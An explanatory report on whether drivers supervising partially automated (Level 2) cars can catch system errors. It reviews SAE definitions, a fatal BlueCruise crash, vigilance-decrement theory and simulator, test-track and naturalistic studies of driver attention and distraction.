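# Human supervision of partially automated driving: can drivers catch system errors, and why do errors go unreported?

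## What a supervising driver is asked to do

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while a human driver supervises it and stays responsible for the trip. Engineers and regulators also call it Level 2, after the six-level scale of SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. Examples include Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and Ford's BlueCruise. These systems make mistakes, and safety depends on the driver noticing and correcting them. Research on how well people supervise machines goes back to the 1950s, much of it in aviation, but studies of drivers supervising automation in their own cars are far newer.

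### An ordinary motorway drive

One example of partial automation is BlueCruise, used in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, an electric SUV. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described how it works after two fatal crashes, in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The driver joins the motorway, centres the car in a lane with visible markings on both sides, looks at the road ahead, holds the wheel and switches BlueCruise on. The car then keeps to its lane, holds the speed the driver has chosen, slows behind slower traffic and speeds up again when the lane clears. On certain motorways with detailed digital maps, which Ford calls Blue Zones, the driver may take both hands off the wheel.

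The driver is responsible for everything else: watching for hazards, judging whether the car is responding to them properly, and taking over at once if it isn't. Some of the situations a driver must handle are hard to anticipate from the driver's seat. Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford designed it this way because sensors at long range can mistake signs and overpasses for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for no reason is dangerous on a fast road. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a crash avoidance system, but it does not mention the 65 mph limit. The car also has a separate automatic emergency braking system, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of that type to react to a stationary vehicle at high speed and at night.

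So at 70 mph, when the car covers about 31 metres every second, a stalled vehicle in the lane is the driver's problem. In San Antonio in February 2024 a Mach-E in hands-free mode struck a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph and killed its driver. Investigators found no record of braking or steering before the impact, by the driver or by the car. The driver of a Chevrolet just ahead had seen the Honda and changed lanes. (The car ran version 1.0 of BlueCruise, and later versions may behave differently.)

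### How Level 2 differs from Levels 3 and 4

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides the moment-to-moment work of driving into subtasks, including steering, speed control, monitoring the surroundings and responding to what turns up there. It groups the last two as "object and event detection and response". A Level 2 system does all of the steering and speed control but only a limited part of the detection and response, as it cannot recognise or handle some events.

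SAE does not list the events that a partially automated car will miss, and they vary by product. The driver therefore doesn't know which events can be left to the car and has to watch for all of them.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | Car | Car | Car |
| Detecting and responding to events | Driver, with limited help from the car | Car | Car |
| When the automation cannot continue | Driver takes over immediately | Person in the driver's seat takes over, normally after an alert | Car brings itself to a safe stop if nobody takes over |
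| Must someone watch the road? | Yes, at all times | No, but someone must be ready to respond | No |

The difference between Levels 2 and 3 matters most here. SAE compares the readiness required at Level 3 to noticing a fire alarm, which a person can do without having watched it beforehand. A Level 2 driver has to keep watch and cannot wait for an alert.

Some Level 2 faults come with a warning. If a camera fails, the car may show a message and switch the automation off. SAE reserves the term "system failure" for malfunctions like this one and excludes brief lapses that result from the design's own limits. If a car doesn't slow for a stalled vehicle because Ford programmed it that way, that is not a system failure in SAE's sense. This distinction is useless to the supervising driver, so this report uses the broader term "system error" for anything the automation does or fails to do that the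 driver should correct. A "silent failure" is a system error that comes without a warning.

Manufacturers assign the levels according to what they intend the system to do, and SAE holds that no set of tests could determine a system's level. A Level 2 label therefore describes the intended division of work between driver and system, not how often the system errs or whether real drivers do their part. By SAE's definition, a driver who ignores the road is still the driver. The chart in SAE Update (2022), the organisation's magazine, reads: "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged".

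### Hands-on and hands-free, motorway and city

Level 2 products differ in what they require of the driver's hands, but drivers who may let go of the wheel still have all the same duties. In the Mach-E's hands-required mode, a sensor measures the driver's turning force on the wheel, and a first visual alert appears after 15 seconds without any. In both modes, a camera on the steering column tracks where the driver is looking, and in hands-free mode it is the only check. These sensors are part of a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to infer whether the driver is attentive. Inferring this is harder once the car does the steering. Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck (2021), in *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring*, point out that speed does not indicate the driver's state while cruise control is regulating it. The driver's body and behaviour can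 still be used as evidence.

The systems also differ in the roads they can be used on. Hands-free BlueCruise works only on approved motorways and up to 80 mph, while the hands-required mode works on any type of road with suitable lane markings and curves. Tesla advertises its more advanced system as able to drive almost anywhere under supervision, including city streets. Supervising on a motorway involves long stretches in which nothing needs correcting, then an event at high speed. In a city, speeds are lower, but junctions, cyclists and parked vans come one after another, and the car has many more chances to err. A finding from one setting may well not hold in the other.

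### The products in October 2026

Tesla's product names have changed several times and now depend on the country. Basic Autopilot, which combines automatic steering with adaptive cruise control, came with every Tesla built between April 2019 and January 2026, according to *Tesla rebaptise son système « Full Self-Driving » en « Tesla Assisted Driving »*, an article on the French site Developpez. The more capable package is still called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States, where it costs $99 a month. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla renamed the package Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October 2026, after the German government called the old name misleading. TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe* reports the same change in the United Kingdom. The driver's duties did not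 change with the name. SAE had already advised against the term "self-driving" in 2021 because people use it for several different things.

European approval is also incomplete. Fakti.bg's *Tesla изоставя името Full Self-Driving в Европа* reports that eight EU states have authorised the system, beginning with the Netherlands. A vote on EU-wide approval, due in October, has moved to December at the earliest. One remaining objection comes from France, which is dissatisfied with how the system checks the driver's attention, according to Centrum.cz's *Tesla v Evropě ustoupila Berlínu a škrtla „Full Self-Driving“* (2026).

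The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has stepped up a defect investigation covering 3.2 million Teslas. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, from spring 2026, describes nine crashes under review. NHTSA found that the system did not detect poor visibility and did not alert drivers until just before impact. The agency has not yet concluded that there is a defect.

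Ford sells hands-free BlueCruise by subscription. Drivers of the 2022 Mach-E without a subscription could still use lane centring and cruise control together, with their hands on the wheel. BMW calls its Level 2 system Highway Assistant and its Level 3 system Personal Pilot. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot is also Level 3. In spring 2026, Land Line described it as the only system above Level 2 that American buyers could get, authorised for certain roads in California and Nevada.

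### Owners and safety drivers

Two kinds of people supervise automated cars. The owner has bought a finished product and uses it for transport. The safety driver is an employee who sits in a vehicle under test and takes over when it makes a mistake. This vehicle is often a prototype that the company eventually wants to run without a driver. SAE International states that a test driver's supervision does not change such a prototype from Level 4 to Level 2.

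Safety drivers and owners have much the same task at the wheel, which is to watch a system that mostly drives well. But an employer can select safety drivers, train them, limit their shifts and require a written report of every takeover, meaning each time the driver resumes steering, braking or accelerating. The purpose of the test is to find the system's errors. An owner has no such employer, only a manual and some on-screen alerts. If safety drivers still miss errors under these better conditions, lack of training can hardly be the whole reason owners miss them.

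### Five links

Suppose that a car with its automation on is doing 70 mph and there is a stalled van 200 metres ahead. The driver has a little over six seconds. For supervision to work, several things have to go right in order:

1. **Stay attentive.** The driver's mind must still be on the job, perhaps an hour into a trip on which nothing has happened. Psychologists call the usual decline in detecting rare signals over time the vigilance decrement.
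2. **Look.** An attentive driver may still be reading the navigation screen at the wrong moment.
3. **Recognise the error.** The driver sees the van, but must also realise that the car is not going to brake for it. This is harder than it sounds, because the car has braked for slower traffic all morning.
4. **Take over in time.** Braking or steering must begin early enough, and be skilful enough, to avoid the van.
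5. **Report.** Afterwards somebody who can fix the system, or regulate it, has to learn what happened.

The first four links work in series, so if one fails, the others can't make up for it. Quick reactions don't help a driver who is looking at a phone. If each link held 95% of the time, given that the earlier ones had held, all four would hold only about 81% of the time (these figures are illustrative). The four links also share the same six seconds, so a driver who takes four seconds to understand that the car won't brake has two seconds left to brake.

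Unlike the earlier links, the fifth, reporting, comes too late to affect the event itself, but it affects whether anyone counts the error. When a driver brakes in time there is no crash, and unless the driver reports the error or the car transmits the right data, the manufacturer may never find out that the system would have hit the van. Good supervision can therefore make a system look better than it is. Even crashes can go unreported. A US rule, the Standing General Order, requires manufacturers to report certain crashes, but they can only report those they know about.

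### Is monitoring a fit job for a person?

Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, argue that the division of labour at Level 2 is wrong from the start. Drawing on their work on human-automation interaction in aviation and military operations, they object that designers automate whatever the technology permits and leave the human to monitor, a task people cannot keep up for long. A driver who only monitors gradually loses track of the situation. Workload is very low for long periods, then rises sharply when something goes wrong, and driving skill may decline from lack of practice. Under the Level 2 definition, the driver must then recognise that the automation should be turned off and immediately take over the whole task, but the system does not have to be designed to help. Canellas and Haga conclude that the resulting crashes are foreseeable and that drivers are not solely to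 blame.

This short opinion article reports no measurements of its own, and much of the research it relies on comes from aviation and other fields besides driving. It gives good reason to expect trouble, but doesn't show how much to expect with a particular car and monitoring system.

The reply is that a human and a machine make different mistakes and so can cover for each other. The system can keep the car in its lane when the driver is bored, and the driver can interpret a police officer's wave. Tesla made a similar argument after a fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida, claiming that drivers supported by Autopilot are safer than those without assistance, provided they use it properly, stay attentive and are prepared to take control at all times. That claim depends on drivers staying attentive, which is the point in dispute. Carmakers have not always made the safety claim, and SAE Update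 observed in 2022 that they generally market Level 2 systems as a convenience.

A little arithmetic shows where the two sides part. Let *e* be the number of system errors per 1,000 miles that need correcting, and *m* the share of them that the driver misses. The number that go uncorrected is then *e* × *m*. With one error per 1,000 miles and a driver who misses 1% of them, one error in 100,000 miles gets through. Now make the system ten times more reliable. If the driver still misses 1%, the figure improves to one in a million miles. But if the driver, lulled by so good a system, comes to miss 10%, it goes straight back to one in 100,000 and the improvement has bought nothing. (Again, the numbers are invented.)

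The reply holds only if *m* stays low as systems improve, but according to the objection, *m* will rise. It also matters whether the car and the driver make different mistakes. Darkness, fog and sun glare can prevent both a camera and a driver from seeing a hazard, and in San Antonio neither the car nor its inattentive driver detected a stationary Honda. A fair test would also have to count the occasions when the car holds its lane or brakes while the driver is inattentive, and compare the overall results with those of the same people driving unaided.

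## Why attention declines during a drive

During the Second World War, radar operators watched screens for hours, looking for faint signals that seldom came. Norman Mackworth, a British scientist, turned this job into a laboratory task and published the results in 1948. His participants watched a hand move round a clock-like dial in equal steps and had to report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. The longer they watched, the more jumps they missed. This decline in detection is called the vigilance decrement. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviews later work and notes that most of the decline on such tasks comes in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off.

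Supervising a partially automated car looks much like the monitoring tasks in which attention declines over time. If the same decline occurs on the road, a driver will miss a larger share of system errors as the trip goes on.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

If the car is not going to brake for the stalled van, the driver stepping in is a hit and doing nothing is a miss. If the car was about to brake anyway, stepping in is a false alarm and leaving it alone is a correct rejection.

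The hit rate can mislead on its own, since a driver who brakes at every shadow will never miss a van. Signal detection theory therefore combines two proportions. *H* is the share of real signals that the person responds to, and *F* is the share of harmless events that the person responds to. The function *z* converts each proportion to a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle (so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28). Then:

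d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The first quantity, d′, is sensitivity, or how well a person can tell signals from harmless events. Someone who is guessing scores zero. The second, c, is the criterion, or how reluctant the person is to respond. A driver with a high c needs strong evidence before braking.

Here is an invented driver whose hit rate falls from 90% to 70% during a trip:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
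|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the trip | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Later, if false alarms stay the same | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| Later, if false alarms fall too | 70% | 1% | 2.85 | 0.90 |

The driver misses the same number of vans in both later cases. When false alarms stay at 5%, sensitivity has dropped a good deal, meaning the driver has become worse at telling which situations are dangerous, whereas when they fall to 1%, sensitivity has hardly changed and the driver has mostly become more reluctant to respond. That reluctance may be sensible up to a point, because a driver who has seen the car brake correctly 200 times has learned that most suspicions are wrong. A rest might restore lost sensitivity, but it gives the driver no reason to become more suspicious.

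Both formulas need a count of harmless events, which is easy to get in a laboratory but nearly impossible on a road, because nobody can say how many times in an hour a driver correctly did nothing. Mishler and Chen (2023), in *Boring but Demanding*, likewise conclude that signal detection measures suit tasks in which events arrive regularly and a few of them are signals, but not those in which signals turn up at random.

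### Too much work, or too little?

There are two families of explanation for the decrement, and they start from opposite descriptions of the job.

According to the overload account, attention declines because continuous monitoring is hard work and uses up a limited supply of mental resources. People who have just done a vigilance task tend to rate it as demanding and stressful, which supports this account. The decline is also larger when the task is harder, for example when the observer has to compare each event with one held in memory.

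According to the underload account, attention declines because the driver has too little to do, so their arousal drops or their mind wanders. Mishler and Chen cite experiments in which heart rate and breathing slowed as detection got worse. Driving researchers also distinguish passive fatigue, which comes from a task that demands very little, from active fatigue, which comes from demanding driving, such as in heavy traffic.

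The underload and overload accounts partly agree. McWilliams and Ward describe passive fatigue as a depletion of attentional resources caused by low demand, and depletion is also the central idea of the overload account. Mishler and Chen favour another theory, that daydreaming itself uses up the resources needed for monitoring. Boredom and overwork would then both leave a driver short of attention by depleting these resources.

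The two explanations predict different effects when the driver gets a second task. If monitoring already exhausts the driver, extra work should make the decline steeper. If the driver is under-stimulated, some extra work should help. Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In an air traffic control simulation, the decline disappeared when controllers had to click on each aircraft as it entered their airspace, and truck drivers in a simulator drove better with a short voice exchange every 15 minutes. But people who watched for a rare letter O among Ds got worse when they also had to hold words or positions in memory, and phone use impairs hazard detection in ordinary driving. According to Mishler and Chen, the helpful tasks were brief and occasional, while the harmful ones ran continuously, loaded memory and overlapped with the watching.

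### Forty minutes in a simulator

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, asked people to watch the road for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. McWilliams and Ward report that the study had 22 drivers and 15 critical events per drive. As the drive went on, participants became much less likely to detect hazards and reacted more slowly. They rated the monitoring as demanding and distressing and found it hard to stay engaged.

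Those ratings fit the overload account, which the same laboratory tested directly a year later. According to Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), the researchers told 60 licensed drivers in a simulator that they would not need the wheel, brake or accelerator. The drivers had to spot vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions, sticking out into their lane, among others that had stopped safely. Greenlee and his colleagues varied how fast these vehicles came by and how many places the driver had to check. Drivers with heavier demands detected fewer hazards. Greenlee told the radio station KTTZ that the task's high demands on attention caused the decline, and that the size of the decline had surprised him.

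Greenlee's experiment is good, but it is weaker evidence about motorways than it seems. Psychologists often draw the relation between arousal and performance as an upside-down U, with performance best at moderate arousal. Adding demands to an already busy task raises arousal past that point, and performance falls. Greenlee's participants regularly had to judge stopped vehicles, so they were already busy. A driver on an empty road at night may have too little arousal, in which case a little more to do would help. An experiment that only adds demands to a busy task can't rule this out.

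The 2018 experiment also had no manual drive for comparison, so its participants' attention might have declined just as much while steering themselves. A 2022 experiment by Greenlee and colleagues included both conditions. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) summarises the experiment. Participants pressed a button when they saw a vehicle stopped unsafely in their lane and ignored those that had stopped safely. In manual driving, their performance held steady over time. With partial automation, they raised more false alarms and got worse at telling dangerous vehicles from safe ones. If they had only become more reluctant to respond, false alarms would have fallen, so this looks like a real loss of sensitivity.

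Körber and colleagues got more mixed results in 2015. Twenty people spent 42.5 minutes on a simulated six-lane motorway with partial automation on, and did a reaction-time task during the drive. Their reaction times did not change significantly, but their pupil size and the frequency and length of their blinks did, and they reported more mind-wandering. An experiment this small could easily miss a modest slowing, so it is weak evidence that reactions hold up. It is also weak evidence of danger, since a driver who blinks differently may still brake in time. It does show that signs of fatigue can appear well before any measurable change in simple reactions.

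### Eight questions in 45 minutes

Mishler and Chen tried to separate the two accounts by adding a second task. They showed 117 students, with an average age of 20.5, a 45-minute video of a simulated Level 2 drive on a desktop monitor. A car passed in the opposite lane about every two seconds, 1,350 in all. Sixty-eight of these cars crossed the centre line, and participants had five seconds to respond to each crossing by pressing the space bar.

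One group had no additional task. A second group also answered eight spoken yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. The remaining participants answered eight questions about the road that required them to look around the scene, such as whether the current speed limit was 55 mph. No question coincided with a hazard.

Across all the participants, the results by quarter were as follows:

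| Quarter of the hazards | Detected | False alarms | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 2.7% | 1.03 s |
| 2 | 96.6% | 2.7% | 1.05 s |
| 3 | 93.4% | 3.5% | 1.12 s |
| 4 | 93.8% | 2.1% | 1.11 s |

Misses rose almost fivefold, from 1.3% to 6.2%. This matters even though the detection rate was still 94%, because misses cause crashes. The 86-millisecond slowing matters far less, because a car at 70 mph travels less than three metres in that time. Most of the decline had occurred by the third quarter, roughly half an hour in, which agrees with the older finding that it levels off.

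By the formulas above, d′ fell from about 4.2 in the first quarter to 3.6 in the last, and c rose from about −0.15 to 0.25. This is a rough calculation from group averages, but Mishler and Chen used related measures that assume less about the underlying distributions and found significant changes in both. So the students became somewhat worse at telling hazards from ordinary traffic, and also more reluctant to press. Part of the reluctance may have arisen because hazards appeared three times a minute in practice but only 1.7 times a minute in the drive. Anyone who noticed the drop had reason to wait for stronger evidence before pressing.

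The group asked general-knowledge questions detected 98.0% of hazards over the whole drive, against 94.5% for each of the other two groups, and their detection rate stopped falling after an early dip. Neither the overload account nor the underload account predicted this. If drivers were overloaded, both kinds of question should have reduced detection, and road questions more so because they compete for visual attention. If drivers were underloaded, both kinds should have improved detection, and road questions the most. Mishler and Chen conclude that both accounts are partly right. Any question makes the driver slightly more alert, but a question about the road also uses visual attention, and for that group the benefit and the harm cancelled out.

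That is possible, but they reached this explanation after seeing the data, and it requires two separate effects to cancel almost exactly (the control group scored 94.53% and the road-question group 94.54%). The road questions may have had no effect. The benefit of the trivial questions is the firmer result, since it is hard to explain by overload alone. Even that benefit was limited, because response times slowed in all the groups. The participants' own ratings did not separate the groups either, as engagement fell and distress rose in all of them. Mishler and Chen caution that people may not be able to monitor their own engagement well. The same caution applies to professional safety drivers who say that their attention does not fall.

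Questions about driving did help in two simulator experiments from North Carolina. NC State University's *How simple prompts can make partially automated cars safer* (2025) reports that participants made six partially automated drives, some with spoken prompts about driving, some with everyday conversation and some with no prompts. When participants were free to do other things at the wheel, answering the driving prompts improved both their monitoring and their takeovers. Bai, one of the researchers, says in AlphaGalileo's *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* that even the unrelated prompts helped, because they kept drivers busy enough. When the researchers instead paid participants to solve difficult anagrams, the prompts were no longer enough.

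The most likely reason road questions helped in North Carolina but not in Mishler and Chen's experiment is that the participants were doing different things beforehand. Mishler and Chen's students were already watching the road, so a question about a speed limit sign could only draw their eyes away from the oncoming cars. A driver who is busy with something else benefits from any question that can only be answered by looking up. If this is right, spoken prompts mainly counter distraction, and there is less reason to expect them to help a driver who is trying to watch but gradually losing attention.

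A message on the car's screen should distract a driver more than a spoken question, because the driver has to look at it as well as think about it. In the poster *Examining Driver Attention in Automated Vehicles*, Proskurin and Greenlee (2025) proposed an experiment on push notifications from the driving console. They predicted poorer vigilance and slower reactions, but the poster presented only a research plan. A conference paper on the same subject, *Examining Driver Vigilance in Partially Automated Vehicles*, followed in August 2025.

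### Real cars

Of the 20 papers that McWilliams and Ward tabulate, 18 used simulators, where participants know they can't be hurt. Measurements in moving cars are harder to make, and so far they show milder declines in attention.

*Driver's Arousal and Workload Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) is the largest road study here. It was conducted at the University of Utah and funded by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity. The study included 71 people aged 21 to 64, who drove on two interstate motorways. The cars were a 2018 Cadillac CT6, a 2019 Nissan Rogue, a 2018 Tesla Model 3 and a 2018 Volvo XC90. Each drive lasted about 20 minutes, with the automation either on or off.

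The participants wore electrodes for heart and brain activity and a small motor on the upper arm that buzzed every three to five seconds. They answered each buzz by pressing a switch on one finger. This is the detection response task, a standard test of mental load. Drivers answer slowly both when they are absorbed in the road and when they are half asleep, so the results are easy to misread. To tell the two apart, the team measured alpha waves at the back of the head, which grow stronger when a person disengages from what they see.

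The differences were tiny. With automation on, drivers took an average of 486 milliseconds to respond, compared with 474 without it, and caught 95% of the buzzes instead of 96%. Heart rate differed by no more than a tenth of a beat per minute. Alpha power was slightly lower with automation, and drivers said they were a little more nervous. Strayer and colleagues took this to mean that drivers paid slightly more attention to the road under automation, the opposite of what the simulator work would suggest.

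There are several reasons to be careful with that reading. The alpha result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049) and explained about 0.1% of the variation. A researcher sat in the passenger seat throughout, and Strayer and colleagues note that people may behave differently when alone or once the novelty has worn off. The buzz came every four seconds, or about 900 times an hour, so drivers did not wait long for a signal. The analysis also averaged each measure over a whole drive, which hides any decline during the drive.

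Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2023), in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, looked at just this change over time. They too used a detection task on real roads with four partially automated cars, among them a Tesla Model 3 and a Cadillac. Eddine and colleagues report the outcome: performance declined more steeply with automation on than in manual driving. (The groups overlap. Strayer and McDonnell worked on both road studies, and Biondi is an author of the paper that summarises the second.)

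The two results can both be true. A driver new to the system may start out slightly more alert than usual, because the car is behaving strangely, and then lose attention faster. Averaged over 20 minutes, the driver's attention would look much as it does in manual driving. Slower responses to the buzzes probably mean that attention was declining. Some doubt remains here too, because they could also mean that drivers were growing more absorbed in the road, though it is hard to see why an uneventful motorway would have that effect.

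*Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023) compared Level 3, where the driver may stop watching, with Level 2 and manual driving. The study recorded the brain activity of 23 people in a prototype based on a VW Golf on a German test track. Each person spent 17 minutes in each mode on a two-kilometre loop, at no more than 50 km/h. In Level 3, people felt sleepier and reported less mental work than in manual driving, and their brain activity changed to match. Level 2 did not differ significantly from manual driving on any of these measures. Having to supervise may keep people awake, at least for 17 minutes, but with 23 participants the study could have missed a small difference.

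The same research group found a difference between Level 2 and manual driving when it measured the brain's response to unexpected sounds. In *From Driver to Supervisor* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023), 30 people drove on a test track while odd noises that they didn't need to respond to played in the car. About 300 milliseconds after an unexpected sound, the brain produces a small electrical response called the P3a, which is larger when the sound draws more attention. The P3a was smaller at both Level 2 and Level 3 than in manual driving. So drivers took in less of what was happening around them when the car was steering, even though they rated Level 2 as no easier than manual driving.

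This finding is open to the same dispute as the simulator results. Supervising may have left the drivers little capacity for stray sounds, as the overload account would have it, or the drivers may have withdrawn from their surroundings. Figalová and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Earlier studies don't agree either, as several found a *larger* P3a in automated driving than in manual driving.

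If attention does leave the driving task, it may simply go somewhere else nearby. Eddine and colleagues had 27 people drive a simulator for ten minutes manually and ten minutes with partial automation, past billboards with company logos, and then surprised them with a memory test. With automation on, participants looked at more billboards and recognised more of them afterwards. They looked at fewer towards the end of the automated drive, but their memory for them was no worse. These drivers were awake and taking things in. They were just taking in adverts, which is little use when the car ahead stops. (Cameras in owners' own cars give better evidence on where drivers look.)

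### How much a motorway resembles Mackworth's clock

In *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016) asked whether driving is a vigilance task in Mackworth's sense. They used the most-cited work on vigilance from each decade since the 1940s to list 18 features that define the classic situation. In this situation, one person watches alone for a long time. The signals are rare, brief, unpredictable and hard to make out, and they resemble the harmless events that keep occurring between them. The work is monotonous, and the watcher gets no feedback on their performance.

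They then checked 69 tasks from 39 publications on driver vigilance against the list. These were all experimental tasks, so the comparison does not cover everyday driving. Thirty-nine of the tasks used signals and responses that occur in driving, such as correcting a drift out of the lane. The other 30 used an artificial signal or response, such as a tone that the driver answered by pressing a button.

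On average, the driving tasks had 36% of the classic features and the artificial tasks had 64%. Cabrall and colleagues conclude that the vigilance decrement overlaps little with what experimenters have studied in drivers, and that researchers should stop assuming the two are alike.

The 36% is hard to interpret because the publications did not specify whether another 46% of the features were present, compared with only 13% for the artificial tasks. Among the features that were specified, about 67% matched the classic situation in the driving tasks and about 74% in the artificial ones, so most of the gap between the two kinds of task comes from poor reporting. For instance, the publications gave the number of signals per hour for only 21% of the driving tasks.

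Mackworth's task does, however, rely on memory more than many driving tasks do. The observer has to compare each jump with the remembered size of the one before. About half of the driving tasks required no such comparison, because the signal is visible in the scene, as when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Performance tends to decline more over time when a task loads memory, which is a reason to expect a smaller decline on the road.

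However, the review covered publications up to 2014, and many of its driving tasks required people to steer and maintain their speed, which kept them constantly occupied. Partial automation takes over that work, making the driver's job more like the one Mackworth studied.

The experiments differ most from real driving in how often signals occur. Cabrall and colleagues cite an old rule of thumb that a task with more than 60 to 90 signals an hour probably no longer tests vigilance. Mishler and Chen used 68 hazards in 45 minutes, or about 91 an hour, which is just above the top of that range. Greenlee used 15 events in 40 minutes, or about 22 an hour. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one relatively advanced automated car on real roads that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, which at 70 mph is once every two to three and a half hours.

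Classic experiments found that people detect rarer signals less reliably, so the laboratory figures may well overstate how well drivers detect errors. But real drivers also have a strong motive to stay alive, and they can talk to a passenger, stop for coffee or switch the automation off and drive, none of which Mackworth's observers could do. Finding out how these factors balance would require studying real drivers.

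Measuring the miss rate on the road would be slow. If a system made one error every 200 miles, a researcher would need 20,000 miles of driving, or nearly 300 hours at motorway speed, to see 100 errors. Comparing the first ten minutes of a trip with the second hour would take many times more driving. Someone would also have to spot the errors that the driver missed and that caused no harm. Experimenters therefore pack dozens of hazards into 40 minutes, so the miss rates they measure can't be applied to people driving their own cars.

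## Where drivers look and how reliance grows

A missed error that does no harm leaves little evidence, but a camera in the car can at least record where the driver was looking. In naturalistic driving studies, cameras film people on their ordinary trips for weeks or months, with no researcher in the car. Most of these studies find that drivers look away from the road more, or for longer, when partial automation is on. Their results differ on whether this increases with experience and on how much harm it does.

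### How a naturalistic study works

One camera typically faces the driver and another faces the road. A third may film the instrument panel to show whether the automation is on, and other equipment logs speed and location. Trained coders then mark in the video when each behaviour, such as phone use, starts and stops. Coders or eye-tracking software also record which area the driver is looking at in each moment, such as the road, a mirror or the centre screen. Researchers focus particularly on glances longer than two seconds, because earlier work links these to crashes.

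These studies show how people behave on their own trips, when a crash could injure them. They provide much weaker evidence about causes, because drivers choose when to switch the automation on. Someone who switches it on when traffic thins out might have reached for a phone then anyway, and in a simple comparison the effect of light traffic would look like an effect of the automation. A camera also cannot show whether a driver who is facing the road has taken in what is on it.

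### Four weeks in a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, gave ten volunteers the use of a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that expects the driver to keep at least one hand on the wheel. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, found that the longer people used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. With cruise control alone, they did these things about as often as in manual driving, or less. (The title uses "disengagement" for a lapse in the driver's attention. Below, the word means the switching off of the automation.)

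A larger analysis followed in Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. It covered 29 people around Boston, but ten of them were the drivers from the first trial, now called group A, so it is only partly a replication. Groups B and C drove the same two cars after software updates. The preprint, *Rinse and repeat* (2024), gives the share of motorway time that drivers spent on anything needing both eyes and hands, such as using a phone or the car's screen, eating or grooming:

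| | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

In groups A and B, people were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, and more distracted by the end. That looks like caution wearing off. But these drivers hardly used the system. In the second fortnight, group A spent about an hour with Pilot Assist on and group B about 36 minutes, all ten drivers together. Group B's 24.7% therefore comes to roughly nine minutes of distraction, and a couple of long breakfasts at the wheel could have produced much of it. (Eating, grooming and similar tasks did account for nearly all of it, while the group's use of phones and screens fell.)

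The same problem affects the best-known number from the first trial. According to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020), Reagan said that drivers who had got used to the system were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. In the later analysis, group A had both hands off for 6.2% of that single hour, or less than four minutes. The odds of having both hands off (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were an estimated 17 times those in manual driving, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 to 88. Drivers probably did let go more often, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

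Group C provides more data, with 26 hours of Pilot Assist driving, and shows a different pattern. These drivers were distracted for about a third of their Pilot Assist time from the beginning, and that share barely changed. In the statistical model, which accounts for repeated observations of the same driver, distraction differed significantly between Pilot Assist and manual driving only in the first two weeks.

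There are several possible reasons group C was so different. The first update had kept the steering active in more places, although the second had made the hands-on-wheel warnings more insistent, which should have helped. The researchers had also changed the training, which stressed the system's limits for groups A and B and its benefits for group C. Group C also drove more and used automation more. Reagan and colleagues suspect that these drivers relaxed sooner because they drove a lot in conditions the system handles well. The trial can't separate that explanation from the others.

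### Longer glances

Touchscreen use is easier to measure than distraction in general, because the car records every touch. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (Ebel, Berger and colleagues, 2022) used data collected from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles between October 2021 and January 2022. Employees used the cars for testing and for ordinary and leisure trips. An eye-tracking camera behind the steering wheel recorded each glance at the screen. After discarding trips with passengers and stretches with poor data, the team had 10,139 sequences of screen use, 714 of them under partial automation.

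The average glance at the screen was 20% longer with partial automation than in manual driving, and 12% longer with adaptive cruise control alone. With partial automation, the odds of a glance lasting more than two seconds were 3.6 times as high, and those long glances matter most for safety. The odds of using the map were 2.3 times as high, but drivers pressed ordinary buttons about as often as in manual driving. Automation affected drivers' behaviour more than speed or the curve of the road did.

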